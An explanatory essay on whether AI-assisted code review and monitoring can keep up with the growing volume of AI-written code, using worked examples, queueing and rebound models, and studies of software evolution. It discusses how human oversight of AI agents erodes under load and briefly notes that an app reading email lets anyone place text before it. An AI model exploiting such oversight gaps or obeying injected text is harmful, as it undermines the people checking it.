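# Will AI-assisted oversight keep pace with the growing complexity of deployed systems?

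## What would it mean for oversight to keep pace?

In software, oversight means checking what a system or its builders do, with the power to stop or correct it. It covers reviewing changes before they go live and monitoring the system afterwards. For example, an engineer at a bank might read a colleague's new payment code and send it back because it skips a fraud check. If the new code goes live and payments start failing, the engineer on night duty might notice and switch it off.

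Until a few years ago, people did most of this work themselves, with help from automatic tests. AI systems now do a good deal of it. They read code for faults, watch other AI systems, sort alarms and search for security flaws. But AI has also made software far cheaper to write, which means more code, more features and more connections between systems to check. Oversight keeps pace if AI's help with checking outweighs the extra checking it creates. This is hard to determine, mainly because there are several things to measure and they can move in opposite directions.

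### The vocabulary

In AI-assisted oversight, an AI system does part of the checking and people keep some of the decisions. For example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses an automated reviewer that runs on Claude to check proposed changes to its code for bugs and security flaws before they can go in, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. When Anthropic looked back at the bugs that had caused earlier incidents on claude.ai, its public service, it found that these reviews would have stopped about a third of them before release.

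Developers usually review code one pull request at a time. A pull request is a proposed change that its author submits for review before merging it into the shared version of the code. For example, a developer who wants to add a "forgot my password" link opens a pull request, and a colleague reads the changed lines, asks for a correction, and then approves the change.

AI agents write a growing share of code. An agent is an AI system that uses tools over many steps, for example to run commands or edit files. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the machines. In about two hours, Claude tried one setting after another, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. Agents therefore add to the oversight load both by producing code that needs review and by acting directly on live systems, where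 a bad command can do damage before anyone has opened a pull request.

Technical debt, integrations and a large attack surface all make later checks of a system harder. Technical debt is shortcuts or poor structure that make later changes and checks take more work. For example, a shop that has copied its tax calculation into six places must find and check all six when the tax rate changes. An integration is a connection through which one system uses another's data or functions, as when a calendar app reads its user's email to find flight bookings. The attack surface is the set of all points at which an outsider could try to enter or misuse a system. An integration can enlarge it. Once the calendar app reads email, an attacker no longer has to get past the login page to reach it, because anyone who can email the user can put text in front of the app.

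Site reliability engineering, or SRE, is the practice, begun at Google, of running large services with software engineering methods. For example, an SRE whose service keeps filling its disks writes a program that adds space instead of adding it by hand. The manual work this eliminates is called toil, which Google's *Eliminating Toil* defines as work that tends to be manual, repetitive and automatable, that leaves no lasting improvement, and that grows in proportion to the service. Starting the same clean-up script every time an alarm goes off is toil, even though the script does the cleaning, because starting it takes a person's time. Much of oversight fits this definition. By Google's standard, an ideally designed service should be able to grow tenfold with no additional work beyond some one-time effort.

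### Four measures

People who claim that AI has made oversight more efficient usually mean that it has reduced human time per item, which is the minutes a person spends on one change, alarm or agent action. The oversight burden is the total human time spent on all items. The checked share is the fraction of changes or actions that a person or machine checks adequately. Escaped harm is the harm that oversight exists to prevent but misses.

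An invented case shows how they can differ. A team makes 100 changes a week, and a person spends an hour reviewing each. Five of the changes contain a serious fault, and careful review catches four, so one gets through. Then the team adopts AI agents and makes 400 changes a week, the same fourfold rise that Google has projected for its own changes. An AI assistant explains each change and marks the suspicious lines, so careful review now takes half an hour per change. Assume that faults are as common as before and that careful review catches the same share of them. The team can either review everything or limit review to the 100 hours a week it has.

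| | Before | After, everything reviewed | After, review held to 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a week | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Human time per reviewed change | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total human time | 100 hours | 200 hours | 100 hours |
| Checked share | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Serious faults that escape | 1 | 4 | 12 |

Time per item has halved in both of the later columns, so a manager who tracked only that number would report success in either case. In the middle column, the review burden has doubled. In the right-hand column, the burden is flat and within budget, but half the changes are released without review and twelve times as many faults reach users. To review everything within the old 100 hours, the team would have to cut careful review to 15 minutes per change. Time per item has to fall as fast as volume rises. Formal models of checking capacity work out this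 condition more generally.

A team under this pressure will probably give all 400 changes a quick look and approve them rather than announce that it has stopped reviewing half its code. Its records will then show a checked share of 100%, which is why the definition includes the word "adequate". That requirement also makes the checked share the hardest of the four to measure, because it is much harder to tell whether reviewers understood the changes than to count their approvals.

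Whether changes read only by a machine count as adequately checked depends largely on how good the machine reviewer is. If the team in the right-hand column added an automated reviewer that caught a third of the faults that would otherwise escape, Anthropic's figure for past incidents, escapes would fall from 12 to 8. That is a real gain, but it would be hard to call the half that no person reads adequately checked. If the reviewer instead caught four in five faults in that half, as a careful person would, the checked share would return to 100%, with 4 escapes and no extra human hours.

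Even then, the team lets through four faults a week instead of one. The rate per change is the same as before, so the team might fairly say it has kept pace. Its users might disagree, because the number of failures affects them more than the rate. To get back to one fault a week at the new volume, review would have to catch 95% of faults instead of 80%, or the changes would have to contain a quarter as many faults on average.

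The invented case also overstates the benefit of AI assistance in one respect, because it counts each change only once. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of people who work with software agents, describe rereading all of an agent's code each time they ask for a fix, because the agent may have changed other parts too. They also find such code slower to read than their own. One developer described their understanding of it as "very surface level".

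### The size of the new load

Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026 (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)), has given figures for how much code there now is to check. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Montoro's report on the filing, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The average daily volume of code per engineer in the three months to September 30, 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to the amended filing quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

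That figure is per engineer, so hiring does not explain the increase. If review time grew in proportion to the amount of code, an engineer who spent an hour a day on review in 2024 would now have 45 hours of review to do each day. To finish in an hour, she would have to review in 80 seconds what used to take her the full hour.

Anthropic had earlier given a much lower number. It wrote that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code a day as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code as of May. Either output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, or the two figures count different things. The second explanation is quite possible, because the earlier figure is for a typical engineer's merged code, while the later one is an average, which a few people running very many agents could raise a lot.

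The growth extends beyond one company. GitHub, where most of the world's developers keep their code, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By the middle of 2026, again according to Anthropic, it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year.

Having 45 times as much code does not mean having 45 times as much value, or 45 times as much to worry about. Anthropic calls lines of code an imperfect measure and thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI, and the company suspected that even this was somewhat high. The 90% figure is also hard to interpret. Montoro points out that Anthropic does not define a "contribution", which could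 be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and does not disclose how much of the code goes into use without human edits. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* makes a similar criticism of an earlier version of the claim. The share depends heavily on whether one counts scripts that people run once and discard, and nobody knows how to convert it into a speed-up for engineers.

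Counting lines poses a different problem for oversight, because some lines need far more checking than others. A reviewer can skim ten thousand lines of sample data in a few minutes but should spend an afternoon on a single line that changes who may read patients' medical records. The calendar app's link to email might take very little code, even though it opens the app to everyone who can send a message. A long pull request that removes five of the shop's six tax calculations adds to the volume of changes but makes the system simpler.

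Counts of merged code also leave out code that people read and then rejected. *SWE-chat*, a study of working sessions with coding agents that *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites, found that only 44% of the code the agents produced survived into commits. Someone still had to look at enough of the rest to decide against it. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), which follows AI-written code after merging, also objects to the usual measures of success, because the number of pull requests and the amount of code don't show whether the code is reliable, secure and maintainable once it is merged.

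### Two expectations

Some people expect machines to take over checking about as fast as they took over writing. *The End of Code Review* (2026) makes the boldest case for this. It argues that human capacity to review does not scale. If AI multiplies what developers produce and a person must still approve each change, the review queue grows with their output, and reviewers start approving whatever looks right and passes its tests. Human approval then slows development without providing real assurance, so the paper concludes that agents should do the reviewing too.

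A model that gets better at writing code will probably also get better at finding what is wrong with it. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, and staff correct it less and less often. A company can also buy more AI review far more quickly than it can train human reviewers.

*Beyond Code Generation* questions what independent evidence is left when one model writes a change and another approves it. Two similar models may well miss the same fault. The paper proposes using different kinds of evidence for risky changes, including tests, security checks, review by the code's owners and a trial release to a small part of the system. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) also recommends that the amount of human attention depend on what the code does, because reviewing everything at the old speed would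 cancel the whole gain from AI assistance, while reviewing nothing would leave no evidence that anyone was in charge. On this view people keep part of the work, and the hope is that their part grows slowly. Europa Press reports that, in the amended filing, Anthropic does not foresee being able to let Claude design and build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

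The opposite expectation is that every saving goes into more production. Rebound is economists' term for the part of an efficiency saving that people use up by doing more of the activity, as when the owner of an economical car starts driving to places she used to walk to. A commentary from O'Reilly, the technology publisher, applies the idea to Anthropic's finding that 27% of AI-assisted work would not otherwise have happened. Some of that work is valuable, but some is work that nobody had thought important enough to do. It now takes up reviewers' time because building it takes almost no effort, while reviewing, testing and maintaining it take as much as before.

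The extra work can itself make a system safer, which complicates the pessimist's case. In April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years, and without AI it would probably not have been done. But some early signs about reviewers' time are worrying. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* cites evidence that as teams adopt coding agents, the number of pull requests rises, review takes longer and reviewers become less thorough. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck, even though its automated reviewer already reads proposed changes. The company attributes this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that have not sped up set the overall pace.

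Both camps expect human time per item to fall, so a study that finds only faster reviews cannot show which is right. Their other predictions differ. If checking becomes automatic as fast as production does, total human time should level off or drop, while the share of work checked holds steady and no more harm gets through. If the savings go into more production, total human time either keeps climbing or stays level because a growing share of the work goes out without a proper check.

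## When do savings on checking get used up?

The human time that checking takes is the product of three quantities:

human hours = volume × share not automated × hours per remaining item

The team in the invented case used to spend 100 hours a week reviewing 100 changes. At 400 changes a week, people can still review only 100 in those hours, so machines must handle the other 300, or 75%. If the changes left to people take 1.5 times as long as the average change used to, people can review only about 67, and machines must handle about 83%. The table gives the share machines must handle to keep human hours flat.

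| Volume compared with before | If remaining items take as long as before | If they take 1.5 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 75% | 83% |
| 10 times | 90% | 93% |
| 45 times | 97.8% | 98.5% |

The last row uses Anthropic's figure for the growth in code per engineer since 2024. The highest percentages are close together, but small differences between them matter a lot, because a team that automates 98% of its checking instead of 96% halves the work left to people.

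A machine counts as handling a change only if nobody has to look at it. An assistant that summarises changes for a reviewer reduces the hours spent on each change, but a person still has to read every one.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on the review of AI output in fields where mistakes are very serious, also multiplies volume by review time, and it adds growth rates. The more spare capacity reviewers have at the start, the longer it takes for the load to exceed their capacity. Suppose that each year volume doubles and review time per item falls by a fifth. The load then grows by 60% a year, and a team with capacity for 1.5 times its current load runs out in about ten months. Doubling the number of reviewers at the start would give the team about another year and a half.

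### The cases left to people

The items left for people will probably take longer than average, because machines tend to handle the easy ones. Suppose that 75 of the team's 100 changes are simple and take 20 minutes each to check, while the other 25 are complicated and take three hours each. A machine that handles every simple change automates 75% of the items but saves only 25 of the 100 hours. If the volume quadruples, people have 100 complicated changes to check, which takes 300 hours.

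*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. A designer who wants to remove the unreliable human operator still leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Bainbridge also argued that automation makes the hard cases harder. People who ran a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who steps in only when the automatic controls fail lacks that feel for the plant when it is most needed. A code reviewer who sees only the 25 complicated changes may be in a similar position, because those changes build on 75 simple ones the reviewer never read.

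Skills also fade without practice. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, models a similar problem in the labour market. If people learn to judge work by doing it, and AI reduces the number of beginners who do it, the supply of experienced judges stays the same until the missing beginners would have become senior, then falls slowly. In Gan's illustration, it takes about two decades from the start of the decline for half of it to occur. Gan has not tested this prediction, and the data to test it do not exist yet.

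Having people watch the machine is not an easy solution. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments that found even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. She also cites a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

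Her paper gives no general figure for how much harder the remaining work becomes, so the factor of 1.5 above is only an illustration. AI could also make that work easier. For example, a tool that explains a complicated change well might cut those three hours to two.

The share left to people may also rise as a system ages. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates teams of people and agents, and assumes rather than measures that agents refer work to people more often as technical debt builds up. If this assumption is right, a team that lets debt build up while it speeds up production will see its automated share fall when it needs that share to rise.

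### When human hours are fixed

Many teams cannot add reviewers as fast as they add changes. Gan's model covers this case by holding human capacity fixed and working out how much gets checked:

checked share = m + (1 − m) × V / (κG), up to a maximum of 1

Here m is the share of checking that machines can do at any volume, V is the human capacity available, G is the number of items, and κ (kappa) is the human capacity needed for the rest of each item's checking. In Gan's illustration, machines can do 20% of the checking and people have capacity for half of the rest, so the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If volume doubles, people can cover only a quarter of the rest, and the checked share drops to 40%.

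As volume keeps growing, the human contribution shrinks towards nothing and the checked share falls towards m, which is 20% in the illustration. If machines could do all the checking, the checked share would stay at 100% at any volume. To get back to 60% after the doubling, machines would have to do 40% of the checking instead of 20%, provided that each task they took over saved people a matching amount of work.

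The model describes only capacity and, as Gan notes, leaves out how many errors the unchecked items contain and how reviewers choose what to check. A team that checks the riskiest 40% of its changes might let through less harm than a team that checks a random 60%.

Human capacity is also less fixed than in the model, as Gan's own example from academic publishing shows. Submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large AI conference, rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026. The number of reviews more than kept pace, rising about 16-fold from 4,764 to 75,859, and each paper has received about four since 2021. From 2025, the organisers maintained this rate partly by requiring every submission to have an author registered as a reviewer, which ties the supply of reviewers to the number of papers.

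It is less clear whether the reviews are as good. Their average length fell from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, and reviewers rated their confidence slightly lower than in 2019. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) cites a report in *Nature* that AI had written 21% of the reviews for one major AI conference.

Ma also points out that the effort of writing a paper used to limit how many plausible but unreliable ones reached reviewers. Now that AI has made writing easy, peer review has to filter out the papers that this effort used to prevent. The O'Reilly commentary makes a similar point about software.

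### Rebound

Volume depends on cost, and the price elasticity of demand measures how strongly. At an elasticity of 1.2, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity people want by about 1.2%. Total spending is price times quantity. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) explains that a fall in price therefore raises total spending if elasticity is above 1, lowers it if elasticity is below 1, and leaves it unchanged if elasticity is exactly 1.

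Suppose that AI halves the effort each check takes, and that the elasticity of demand for checks with respect to effort is constant. At an elasticity of 1.2, people do 2.3 times as many checks, and total effort rises by about 15%. At 0.5, they do 1.4 times as many, and total effort falls by about 29%. With no extra checks it would have fallen by 50%, so the extra checks use up about two-fifths of the saving. When this rebound uses up more than the whole saving, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

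Nobody seems to have measured this elasticity for human review, but there are estimates for purchases of AI itself. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* predicts that demand for running AI models will have an elasticity above 1, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate short-run elasticities only just above 1, which they take to leave little room for a Jevons paradox. *State of AI* (2026), which examines 100 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) of use on the OpenRouter platform, finds that demand responds only weakly to price overall, although total use of some very cheap models rose sharply as customers built them into more products. An elasticity near 1 would mean that companies' spending on machine checking stays about level as it gets cheaper, but we could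 not infer from it how many hours their staff spend on review.

With human review, the number of changes developers make depends on the total time needed to write and check each one. Suppose a change used to take four hours to write and one hour to check, and AI cuts both to half an hour. The total falls from five hours to one. Even if the elasticity of demand for changes is only 0.5, the team then makes 224 changes where it used to make 100, and its checking time rises from 100 hours to 112. If AI had halved the checking time but left the writing time the same, the team would have made about 105 changes and spent 53 hours checking them, so most of the saving would have lasted.

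The main reason to doubt that faster review will reduce the total work of review is that the effort needed for writing has fallen by more than the effort needed for checking. Even if demand responds only weakly to that drop, the extra writing to check can use up the saving.

Cheaper machine checking might lead organisations to check more, which would use up some of the savings. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) discusses Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI built to make quick, structured decisions inside other software and named after Jevons. Hill's "Jevons hypothesis" is that organisations will use much more machine evaluation if its cost and delay fall far enough, they have a lot of unmet demand for it, and other costs do not dominate. A company that used to sample a tenth of its transactions might check them all. It might also assess a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three,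 check work at every stage instead of only at the end, or have one AI system check another's verdicts.

Hill presents this as a hypothesis to test and lists conditions under which he would expect little or no rebound. The organisation may have little unmet demand for evaluation, or more evaluations may add little value. Setting up the checks and reviewing their results may cost far more than running the model. Laws or professional rules may limit automation, or people may not trust the evaluator enough to use it. The rebound may also be partial, with routine evaluation becoming plentiful while high-stakes evaluation stays scarce.

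More machine checking could raise or lower the human workload. Suppose that a bank's staff used to check 1,000 of every 10,000 payments. An AI system now checks all 10,000 and passes the doubtful ones to the staff. Their workload falls only if the system passes on fewer than 10% of payments. If doubtful payments take 1.5 times as long to resolve as the old random sample did, the break-even point drops to 6.7%. The share of items that a tool refers to people is therefore one of the most useful numbers to know about it, as is its error rate on the rest.

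### Stretched systems

In economics, rebound happens because people respond to lower costs. Researchers who study how people work in hospitals, cockpits and control rooms describe a broader effect, which they call the law of stretched systems and credit to Lawrence Hirschhorn. *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (Woods, 2002) states that "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity" and that people exploit any improvement to reach a new intensity and tempo of activity. *Human factors in control* (Hollnagel, 2023) applies the law to improvements made for any reason. On this view, a company that bought an AI reviewer would end up releasing software faster, even if it bought the reviewer to make the software safer.

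Woods quotes a review of military technology in the Gulf War. Designers meant much of the equipment to reduce fatigue and simplify operators' tasks, but commanders used the improvements to demand more of the same people.

In Hollnagel's example from air traffic control, an airport handles 50 arrivals an hour, and each takes about 14 radio messages, or about 700 messages an hour in total. One standard instruction takes 4.7 seconds to say. If every message were that long, they would fill about 55 minutes of every hour, not counting the time pilots take to read them back. Controllers use a shorter, non-standard version that takes 3 seconds, which reduces the total to 35 minutes. The airport could hardly handle that many arrivals if everyone went back to the standard wording.

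"Law" is too strong a word for this claim. Woods himself calls such statements "law-like" and bases them on observational studies of workplaces that had adopted new technology. None of the versions specifies how much of an improvement an organisation uses up, how quickly it does so, or how to measure capacity. So if a team still has time to spare a year after it adopts an AI reviewer, a defender of the law can reply that the stretching has not happened yet.

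Hirschhorn's law also has counterexamples. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005), which applies the law to hospitals, describes "high reliability" organisations that keep a fairly fixed distance from the point at which accidents become likely. Its examples are American commercial aviation and nuclear power, both industries in which regulators watch that distance. It therefore seems better to call the law an observed tendency of organisations under pressure to produce more, and one that outside rules can hold back.

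A safety margin can also shrink without anyone intending it. Cook and Rasmussen describe organisations that exceed their own limits, suffer no accident, and gradually come to treat this as normal. They warn that this could cancel the safety gains from new information technology. Similarly, a software team might learn to trust its AI reviewer and start merging riskier changes.

One could test this tendency in software by measuring reviewers' spare time before a new tool arrives, just afterwards, and a year later. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests suitable measures, including the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, the time spent on each, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. To protect spare time, it also proposes that a company set a maximum load per reviewer. Above that limit, the system would have to slow down, pause its less important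 agents or add reviewers.

### Why the last spare capacity matters

Spare capacity is useful when something goes wrong, though it looks like waste before then. Cook and Rasmussen describe hospitals in which every bed is full as "going solid," nuclear-industry slang for a boiler that has filled completely with water. A boiler is manageable while it has some steam in it, but becomes dangerous and hard to control once it is full.

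In the paper's main example, staff at a large American hospital were finishing an operation and had nowhere to take the patient. The recovery room was full, partly because a patient there was waiting for an intensive-care bed. The patient in that bed was well enough to move to an ordinary ward, but the ward bed was occupied by a man who was ready to go home and waiting for a relative to collect him. His wait therefore held up the operating theatre. With even one spare bed along the chain, the delay would have stayed on the ward.

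The hospital remained in this state for about five weeks, and the shortage created extra work. Senior managers got involved in decisions about individual beds, and the hospital created a new nursing post to allocate them. Cook and Rasmussen write that in such conditions some staff keep a recovered patient in intensive care to hold the bed for someone else, which makes the shortage worse. They also acknowledge that a full hospital may be in better financial shape because it spreads its fixed costs over more patients, which helps explain why managers let it fill up.

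A simple queueing model shows why delays grow so suddenly as a reviewer nears full capacity. In the model, changes reach a single reviewer at random, and some take much longer to review than others. On standard assumptions, the average time from a change's arrival to its approval is the average review time divided by the share of the reviewer's time that is free. If a review takes half an hour on average, a change takes an average of 2.5 hours to get through when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 10 hours when the reviewer is busy 95% of the time, even though the busier reviewer does only 19% more work. Several reviewers who share a queue can run closer to full capacity before delays build up, but their delays eventually grow in the same way.

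A small cut in review time can also shorten delays a lot, which may be why new tools make such a good first impression. Suppose a tool shortens reviews by about a sixth for the reviewer who is busy 95% of the time. She is now busy 80% of the time, and the average delay drops from 10 hours to about 2. If her manager then sends her 19% more changes, she is busy 95% of the time again and the delay rises above 8 hours. People waiting for a review would then notice little improvement, even though each review still takes about a sixth less time than before.

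*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, uses this kind of model for the decisions that agents refer to people. Once decisions arrive faster than people can review them, the expected wait grows without limit. Oversight can fail well before that, because a person can stop a harmful action only while it is still reversible. Suppose that a bank can recall a transfer within four hours and that each review takes half an hour. If the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, a transfer waits two hours on average before review, but at 95% it waits nine and a half hours. *SARC* therefore requires the system to refuse an action if nobody can review it in time. This prevents the harm, but the shortage of reviewers then delays the business, and managers may want to loosen the rule.

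Reviewers may also respond to a long queue by checking less. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer whose other tasks wait while they check an AI draft, so they check a draft only if it looks risky enough to justify the delay. The more serious the delay, the more drafts go unchecked. This may be a sensible use of limited time, but the share of drafts checked falls even though no one decided to lower it.

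### Reasons to expect some savings to last

Savings that go into more activity can still be useful. If the bank's staff work the same hours as before but every payment now gets checked, the bank saves no labour but probably stops more fraud. The law of stretched systems predicts more activity, but not whether that activity is worthwhile. Escaped harm should fall if the saved hours go into more thorough checking, but it may well rise if they go into more features.

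Demand for checking can also run out. Constant elasticity is convenient for working out examples, but a bank cannot check more than all of its payments, and the twentieth criterion it checks them against will probably catch less than the third. Once an organisation makes every check it has a use for, it keeps any further savings. The limit on how much software people want is harder to see, and the number of items to check can keep growing until they reach it.

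The strongest reason for optimism is that machine checking is getting cheaper very fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. On average, that cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. At the average rate, a machine review that costs $10 today would cost less than a dollar in a year, and a team could afford to give every change the scrutiny it now reserves for a few.

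How fast AI gets cheaper varies with the task and the age of the capability. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of about 24-fold and 3-fold a year for two mathematics tests. Customers may also spend the savings on better models. According to a talk abstract from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), the average price users paid stayed fairly flat even as the price of a given level of intelligence fell.

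Cheaper machine checking also saves few human hours unless it lets people stop reviewing. If a person's half-hour review costs $50 and the accompanying machine review costs $1, a 13-fold fall in the machine's price saves less than 2% of the total. The large saving comes when the machine is good enough to replace the person's review. Running more copies of it may not make it good enough. Hill cites a study in which nine leading models, acting as judges, supplied only about as much information as two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

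Gan assumes that people will keep doing some fraction of evaluation however capable AI becomes, because organisations cannot fully delegate certification, liability and responsibility for a judgement. Suppose people review 5% of changes and each review takes as long as before. Human hours would return to their old level once volume had grown 20-fold, and would be more than double that level at 45-fold. They would stay flat only if the fraction kept shrinking as fast as volume grew.

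## Does deployed software keep growing more complex?

Software that people rely on may need more checking as it ages, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Its owners may have to change it more often, and each change may take longer to understand. The best-known claims about how software ages are Meir Lehman's "laws of software evolution". Lehman began the subject with a confidential study of programming at IBM in 1969.

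### Lehman's laws

*The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reviews four decades of research on the laws. It reports that the 1969 study had no effect on how IBM worked. Lehman and his colleague Belady then analysed the release records of OS/360, an operating system for IBM's large computers. The records gave the number of modules (the separate parts of a program) in each release, how many of them had changed, and what the release had cost. In 1974 Lehman proposed three laws based on this one system. There were eight by the time he last revised them, in 1996.

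The laws apply to what Lehman called E-type programs, which serve a human activity, such as a payroll system or a hospital's booking system. A program that only has to meet a fixed specification, such as one that sorts a list, can be correct and finished, but a booking system can't be, because the hospital keeps changing and staff who use the system think of new things they want from it. Most software that needs oversight after release is of this type.

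Four of the laws bear on oversight. In their 1996 form, they are roughly as follows:

- Continuing change: people must keep adapting a program, or it becomes less and less satisfactory to use.
- Continuing growth: people must keep adding to what a program can do, or its users become dissatisfied.
- Increasing complexity: as people change a program, it becomes more complex and harder to change, unless they do work to prevent this.
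- Declining quality: a program's quality appears to decline unless people rigorously adapt it to changes around it.

Under the law of increasing complexity, software becomes more complex unless someone manages its complexity, but that condition is easy to overlook. *Detection, Classification and Prevalence of Self-Admitted Aging Debt* (2025), for example, describes what happens if nobody manages complexity, then concludes that software "invariably" becomes more complex. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026), which discusses the law in connection with AI coding agents, keeps the condition.

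With the condition, the law mainly means that either each change gets harder or someone spends time keeping the program in order. Suppose a team spends 100 hours a week on review, and the same review takes 10% longer each year if nobody tidies the code. After five years, it takes 161 hours a week. If 20 hours a week of tidying would have kept review at 100 hours, the team would be spending only 120 in total. But for almost two years, skipping the tidying takes less time, which may be why teams put it off.

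The condition also makes the law hard to test. If a program's complexity stays level, the law may be wrong, or the developers may have done enough work to keep it level. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how much effort went into tidying the code, which release records rarely include.

### Growth

In *Towards a better understanding of software evolution* (2011), Neamtiu, Xie and Chen tested all eight laws on nine open-source programs, including the SQLite database and the file-sharing server Samba. They analysed 705 official releases covering a combined 108 years of development. For most laws, they chose several measures, fitted a trend to each measure in each program, and checked whether the trend was statistically significant. Only the laws of continuing change and continuing growth held for all nine programs.

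Neamtiu and colleagues were almost certain to find continuing change, because they chose programs that people were still developing. Their result on growth is more informative, since developers could have kept changing a program without making it bigger. Samba grew from about 5,500 lines of code in 1993 to more than a million in 2009, while Quagga, which runs network routers, grew by only 14% in five years.

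*Studying the evolution of PHP web applications* (Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou, 2015) also confirmed both laws. It examined 30 web applications written in the language PHP, including WordPress and Drupal, which many websites run on. Herraiz and colleagues found that every study of open-source software in their main comparison supported both laws.

Growth is often uneven. BIND, a program that translates internet names into addresses, shrank from 254,000 lines to 206,000 in a single release when its developers rewrote two components. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) measured entropy, a statistical gauge of disorder in code. Entropy hardly changed over some stretches of 200 saved changes, but over some stretches of 50 it doubled and then fell by 10% to 50%. Reviewers who can handle the average load may therefore still fall behind during a busy month.

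Lehman expected growth to slow down as complexity built up. The computer scientist W. M. Turski turned this idea into a formula:

new size = old size + effort ÷ (old size)²

If the effort per release stays the same, a program that took 10 releases to reach a certain size needs about 80 to reach twice that size. Growth slowed in seven of the nine programs that Neamtiu and colleagues studied, but when they measured size in lines of code, only one slowed at the rate the formula predicts. Samba's growth accelerated, and so did Linux's for years before it became steady. Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou point out that growth may slow because a mature program's size slows its developers, or because they have less left to add.

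### Parts and connections

One reason to expect complexity to rise faster than size is that any component of a system could interact with any other. A system with n components has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 components have 45 pairs and 20 have 190. Doubling the number of components more than quadruples the number of pairs in which a change to one might disrupt the other. If a reviewer had to consider every pair, large systems would soon be impossible to check.

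Real systems have far fewer links than possible pairs of modules. Suh and Neamtiu, in *Studying Software Evolution for Taming Software Complexity*, report that one version of BIND had 218 modules and 1,338 links between them. Fewer than 6% of the 23,653 possible pairs were linked, and the average module was linked to about 12 others. If that average stayed at 12 as BIND grew, doubling the number of modules would only double the number of links, even though the number of possible pairs would roughly quadruple.

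Programmers use modular design to keep the links between parts of a program few. Each module does one job, and the rest of the program can use it only through an interface, a short list of requests it accepts. For example, a shop's payment module might accept a request to charge a card and report whether the charge went through. If a developer changes how the module contacts the bank, a reviewer doesn't need to reread the code for the shopping basket, the stock records or anything else that uses the module.

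Most changes seem to stay behind such boundaries. *Towards a Better Understanding of Software Evolution*, an earlier study by the same group (Xie, Chen and Neamtiu), compared changes inside functions (small named pieces of code) with changes to how other code calls them. The second kind averaged only 3% to 6% of the total, depending on the program. Reviewers can probably stop at the boundary less often than these figures suggest, because a function can start returning prices in euros instead of dollars without any change in how other code calls it.

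Changes also cluster in certain parts of the code. In SQLite, a fifth of the functions accounted for about two-thirds of all changes to functions. Reviewers who know that fifth well can review many of the changes without knowing the rest of the program as well, although code that changes often also tends to contain more errors.

### Has complexity risen?

Neamtiu and colleagues used several measures of complexity, including cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths a program can take through its code, so each "if" adds to the count. They also counted links between modules and calls from each function to others. To allow for growth, they divided the first two measures by the number of possible pairs of modules. The table shows how many of the nine programs had a significant upward trend.

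| Measure | Programs in which it rose |
|---|---|
| Total paths through the code | 9 of 9 |
| Total links between modules | 9 of 9 |
| Paths per possible pair of modules | 3 of 9 |
| Links per possible pair of modules | 1 of 9 |
| Average calls per function | 2 of 9 |

The totals rose in every program, as expected in growing programs. The other measures mostly didn't rise, so the group concluded that it could not confirm the law of increasing complexity.

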